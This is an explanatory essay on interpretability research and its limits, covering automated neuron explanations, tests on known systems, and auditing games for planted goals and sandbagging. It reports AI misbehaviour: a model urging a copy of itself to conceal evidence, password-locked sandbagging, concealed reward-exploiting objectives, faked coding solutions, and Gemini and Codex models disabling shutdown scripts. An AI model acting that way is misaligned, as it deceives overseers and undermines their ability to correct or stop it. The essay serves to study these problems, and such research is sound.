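TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* summarises Horvitz and West's reasons. AI systems increasingly design and improve other AI systems, so people may see better results without knowing what produced them, which Horvitz and West call operational opacity. In what they call interactional opacity, AI agents communicate with one another in ways the agents can interpret but that drift away from human language. Agents that work with people for a long time may also learn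 what their users want and fear, while the users understand the agents less and less. Horvitz and West also worry that people will "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI".

They don't think anyone has to understand every weight. Partial understanding can still reveal a risk before people depend on the system so heavily that they can't change it. They recommend that AI systems which help develop other systems also produce explanations people can examine, and that researchers encourage agents to communicate in ways people can still understand.

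*A Moment in Time for AI* (Horvitz, 2024) already contained the old complaint that capabilities were emerging faster than people's understanding of the principles behind them. The claim that the window is narrowing goes further, because it implies that some things will be harder to learn later.

This is most plausible for communication between agents. Developers can still insist on readable messages fairly easily, but changing the format will be much harder once thousands of products depend on it. The argument based on AI systems designing other AI systems is less clear. People never designed the mechanisms inside language models, and a model's weights are just as accessible if an AI system wrote the training code. But people would lose their knowledge of how training works, one of the few things they now understand well.

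How far people fall behind also depends on how much carries over. Suppose a share s of what researchers know still holds for each new generation of models, and they add r findings per generation. The number of findings that hold at any time settles at:

r / (1 − s)

If researchers make 10 findings about each new model and half of all findings carry over to the next, the number that still hold levels off at 20. Doubling the pace of research raises it to 40, while raising the share that carries over to 90% raises it to 100. Findings aren't equal units, and newer models may contain more to explain. But researchers may gain more by choosing questions whose answers will last than by working faster.

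### Using AI systems to study AI

Researchers can also use AI systems to speed up the work. If a person needed five minutes to describe each of Qwen3-32B's 1.6 million neurons, the whole set would take about 68 years of full-time work. Tigges and colleagues have already used AI agents to write their neuron descriptions.

If such tools become good enough, researchers could examine every new model from scratch and might not need to generalise. Trott considers this objection and replies that they would still need a theory of how models resemble one another to make sense of the separate results. Generalising is also useful because a developer deciding whether to train a model needs some idea of what it will be like, and nobody can run a tool on a model that doesn't exist yet.

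AI-written explanations could let researchers keep up with new models, but only if someone can check them. If people check a random sample of 300 descriptions of Qwen3-32B's neurons and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of all the descriptions are wrong. That could still leave about 16,000 wrong descriptions, possibly including those of the neurons that matter most for safety.

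Using another AI system as a checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. Heap and colleagues had a language model write and grade descriptions of features, and its scores often failed to distinguish trained networks from random ones. Two systems trained on similar text might both accept the same plausible but false explanation. A system might also have reason to mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence, so researchers shouldn't assume that a model will report honestly on a closely related model.

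Mathematicians have dealt with a similar problem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check far too many cases to check by hand. Many mathematicians were uneasy about a proof that nobody could read in full. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced that he had verified the theorem with a proof checker, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from fixed logical rules. People could trust the proof without reading all of it, as long as they trusted the checker and the statement of the theorem.

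Explanations of language models have no such checker, because researchers haven't agreed on a formal definition of a correct explanation. The closest substitute is to have the AI system predict the result of an intervention before anyone performs it. People can compare the prediction with the result even if they can't follow the explanation behind it. But this tests only the interventions they try, and an explanation could pass while being as complicated as the model it describes. People would then predict the model better without understanding it any better.

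## How the methods do on systems whose workings are already known

Researchers can test a method on a system they already understand, which is useful because there is no automatic way to verify explanations of language models. If the method misses a known answer, there is little reason to trust what it finds in Claude or Llama. Success is weaker evidence, since a method that works on an easy case may still fail on a harder one. Tests on known systems reveal what a method misses or misdescribes, whereas tests on random networks reveal false positives.

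### Studying a microprocessor as if it were a brain

The best-known test of this kind used a microprocessor rather than a neural network. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip's silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip, record every transistor and switch off any of them. They treated three early video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

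Computer science students learn how a microprocessor works. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and then its arithmetic unit might add the numbers held in two small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead researchers to this description.

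"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports an experiment that removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 made no difference. The remaining 385 mattered for only one or two of the games. Each of these belongs to a simple component, such as an adder, that one game needed while starting and another didn't. A neuroscientist who found brain cells like these might wrongly conclude that some of them were specifically for Donkey Kong.

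Other methods also gave misleading results. Some transistors' activity varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A clustering method sorted the transistors into several types, even though the chip has only one. Another method summarised all the activity in six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory. Both are real, but finding them doesn't explain how the chip adds two numbers.

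A lack of data can't explain these failures, because the researchers had complete recordings and could intervene anywhere, as people with a language model's weights can. Some of the same mistakes are just as easy to make with a language model. If switching off a feature stops a model from naming capitals, the feature may do something more general that naming capitals requires. A probe can mislead in the same way as the brightness measurements. Removing parts can be even less informative in a language model, because other parts may take over.

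Researchers can avoid some of the other mistakes. A whole game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and Jonas and Kording say removing transistors might have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single sum. With a language model, researchers can run two prompts that differ by a single word and copy internal values from one run into the other, instead of removing parts of the model. This is called activation patching. They could do the same on the chip by running a program that adds 2 and 3, replacing the 2 in its register with a 7 from another run, and seeing the answer change from 5 to 10. This would show what the register holds, which removing its transistors wouldn't.

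The chip was also a poor place to look for anything specific to one game. Donkey Kong and Space Invaders run on the same chip and differ in the program stored in the cartridge. A language model's weights contain much of what it has learned about particular subjects, so it's more reasonable to search them for something specific to Texas. On the other hand, engineers already knew what a good description of the chip looked like, and nobody can be sure that a good description of a language model exists.

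### Transformers built to a known design

A closer test would use a transformer that runs a program somebody wrote. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) made this possible with a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer's weights without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language designed to match what transformers can compute. Operations on single tokens become feed-forward layers, and operations that move information between tokens become attention layers.

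One program calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. Given "xacx", a feed-forward layer marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention layer then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Each token's vector has one entry for its mark and another for its average. Researchers can test an interpretability method on this model by checking whether it finds the marks, the averages and the layers that compute them.

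Unlike typical trained models, compiled models have mostly zero weights and store each variable in its own subspace, so a method could do well on them and still fail on a trained network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that compiled models also often have more layers than they need.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make the weights more realistic while still knowing which circuit each model implements. They trained 86 small transformers to carry out known circuits, 85 of which came from compiled programs. During training, they repeatedly replaced a value in the intended circuit with its value on another input and made the same swap in the matching part of the transformer. They penalised the transformer whenever its output differed from the circuit's.

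This isn't enough to ensure that the transformer uses only the intended circuit. Suppose a network is meant to compute 3x + 2 in part A, but its output is actually the sum of three parts:

A = 3x + 2

B = x

C = −x

The output is always right because B and C cancel out, and swapping A's value always has the intended effect. But when x is 1, giving B the value it would have if x were 4 changes the output from 5 to 8, although B isn't supposed to matter. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped values outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output.

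They then used the models to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output, clearly beat a method that learns which parts to switch off (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which relied on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had given a much less clear result. A fast approximation based on gradients did poorly, but a more careful version rivalled ACDC.

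The benchmark is useful for ranking methods, but the top-ranked method might still fail on Claude. Each transformer in the benchmark performs a single task, so it has too few features to show superposition. The benchmark may also favour methods that work by swapping values, because the researchers trained the transformers to respond to swaps exactly as the circuit requires, which ordinary training doesn't do.

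### Searching for a planted secret

Researchers can train a large chatbot to have a particular goal or habit and ask other people to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and trained it to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

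This is weaker evidence that looking inside models works than it might seem. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that investigators had a dataset containing some of the documents used to plant the objective. These documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search". Searching the training data is a good way to audit a model if the developer shares the data, but it doesn't test whether anyone can read a model's goal from its activations.

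*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the auditors lost. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities by doing worse on a test than it could. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits meant to mislead the auditors.

A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. In another 80 person-hours, when they could also train the models, they got two right, still fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

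Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example from the test restored its full performance. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had hidden anything. This uncertainty matters less to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team of auditors and so few models can't provide reliable success rates.

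Sheshadri and colleagues got a larger sample by using an AI agent as the auditor. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 habits, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each habit in four ways, which made 56 models, and trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. An attempt counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

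For comparison, the agent also tried plain questioning, in which it could only chat with the model and set its instructions. These are some of the results:

| Tool added to plain questioning | Needs activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, with no chat format | No | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| The model completes an answer that starts with chosen words | No | 51.6% |
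| Summaries from another automated audit | No | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted in a direction meant to make the model honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a varied set of prompts written by another language model. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these tools did no better than plain questioning. In some attempts the agent could have the model under study continue raw text, but in two thirds of those it never did.

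The methods that use activations were generally disappointing. On the easiest group of models, five such methods succeeded 46.9% of the time on average, compared with 40.2% for plain questioning. On the half of the models trained more strongly against confessing, these methods did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than plain questioning. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any group.

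Tools that examine a model's internals did help in particular cases. One model had a habit of being sceptical about specific laws regulating AI. In one version of this model, an agent using only plain questioning found the habit in 1 of 16 attempts. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. But with each of two tools that only use text, the agent found the habit 15 times.

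A method may also uncover a clue that the agent fails to use. In a model that faked solutions to impossible programming problems, the sparse autoencoder revealed features for the format of programming competitions. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not discover the faking. A better investigator might have discovered it, so these success rates depend on the agent's skill as well as the tools.

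Every model in this benchmark has a planted habit, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would accuse a harmless model. In the sandbagging game, false accusations were the auditors' most common mistake.

### Are planted behaviours like natural ones?

The results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the habits. Some models learned a habit from documents describing it, and others from conversations demonstrating it. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but only 22.2% of the time on models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Both groups had the same 14 habits, and the gap between them was larger than the gain from adding the best tool to plain questioning.

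The best tool, which has the model continue raw text, probably also benefited from the way researchers had planted the habits. It revealed the habit in 86.6% of attempts on the models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. Those models had learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which they had shown the habit, and continuing raw text may have led them to produce similar text. A habit that a model picked up by accident usually wouldn't come with thousands of documents describing it.

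Sheshadri and colleagues also cite evidence that narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model's activations. A habit that develops gradually during ordinary training might be more spread out and harder to find. The same evidence suggests that examining activations can be useful, since an AI agent that compared them before and after narrow training identified the subject of the training better than prompting-based methods did. But this comparison requires a copy of the model from before it acquired the habit.

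Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. In the sandbagging game, one team deliberately tried to fool the other, as a malicious developer might. Its models had learned to do badly without reasoning about it, whereas a model that sandbagged for its own reasons might reveal the sandbagging in its written reasoning. But Taylor and colleagues think that training might restore performance more easily in a password-locked model than in one with its own reasons to sandbag.

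Researchers can study natural behaviour instead, but then they have no known answer to check their findings against. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of cases on some of Anthropic's existing tests. Researchers suspected that the model recognised the tests, so they subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, and the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind uses this as a leading example of useful interpretability, but notes that the direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. The team doesn't think this happened, but nobody can confirm that as they could for a planted habit.

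### How much understanding is enough?

These results matter for a dispute over whether researchers should still try to understand models completely. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) describe reverse-engineering a network as the field's primary objective, but say that most current research addresses only fragments of it. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering and adopted what it calls a pragmatic approach.

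Under this approach, researchers start with a problem that matters for safety and choose a related task with a result they can check. The task might be to find a planted goal or predict which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. They try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model.

The team's best argument comes from its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, it tried to make them copy activations more accurately while using few features, but it didn't know what a given amount of error meant for understanding. It learned more from trying to use the autoencoders. For example, it expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team still thinks sparse autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

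The team also found that simple methods can be enough, without examining activations. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve maths problems and could disable a script that would shut it down. It sometimes disabled the script even after being told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems came first. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

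According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people manage if other methods catch the rest. This depends on whether the methods miss different things. A method this good would catch 81% (90% of 90%) and miss 19%. Adding a second such method would reduce the share missed to about 3.6% if the two made independent mistakes, but would not reduce it at all if they missed the same things.

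*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by a researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding models. It compares some practical fixes to changing a program's settings until it seems to work. Someone who doesn't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working, and future models may be very different from today's. This is the strongest reason to want more than good results on current tasks. One reader adds that if developers rely on a partial signal, such as a lie detector, training may teach a model to evade it, but that understanding why the model lies might let them correct the cause directly.

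The essay also argues that full understanding is a precise enough goal for researchers to measure progress toward it. They can replace a model's activations with values predicted from their explanations, or delete everything outside a proposed circuit, and see how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement.

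Results on weaker tests have improved somewhat. A well-known circuit from 2022 explained one simple behaviour using over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total. The OpenAI researcher and colleagues have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they trained new models to be easier to interpret, so this doesn't show they could do the same for an existing model.

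Very small networks give a sense of how far away full understanding is. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026 by the Alignment Research Center, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC wants an explanation that lets someone work out a network's accuracy from its weights, at least as efficiently as by testing it on random examples. One network with 10 weights has to say which of two numbers is smaller. ARC's explanation predicts an error rate of

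1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 in 13,000

which is very close to the measured rate.

ARC thinks it more or less fully understands a network with 32 weights, but not one with 432. The largest Llama 2 has about 160 million times as many weights as the second network. That network finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC's researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons do. One, for example, keeps track of the largest number before the latest one. They used the same idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and the researchers couldn't turn what they knew into a good enough estimate of the trained network's accuracy. They had found a good way to do the task, but not exactly how the trained network does it.

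ARC's standard is stricter than most people need, since anyone can estimate a model's average accuracy by testing it. The standard would be more useful for failures too rare to appear in any practical number of tests, which is one of the applications ARC has in mind.

One reader of the OpenAI researcher's essay objects that full understanding is unattainable even for a single question about a model, because certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model could make the answer wrong. This is a good objection to promising certainty, but it applies at least as much to the pragmatic approach. If an auditor finds every goal planted in a benchmark, that is good evidence that the method can find similar goals, but much weaker evidence that a new model has no goal of a kind that nobody thought to plant.
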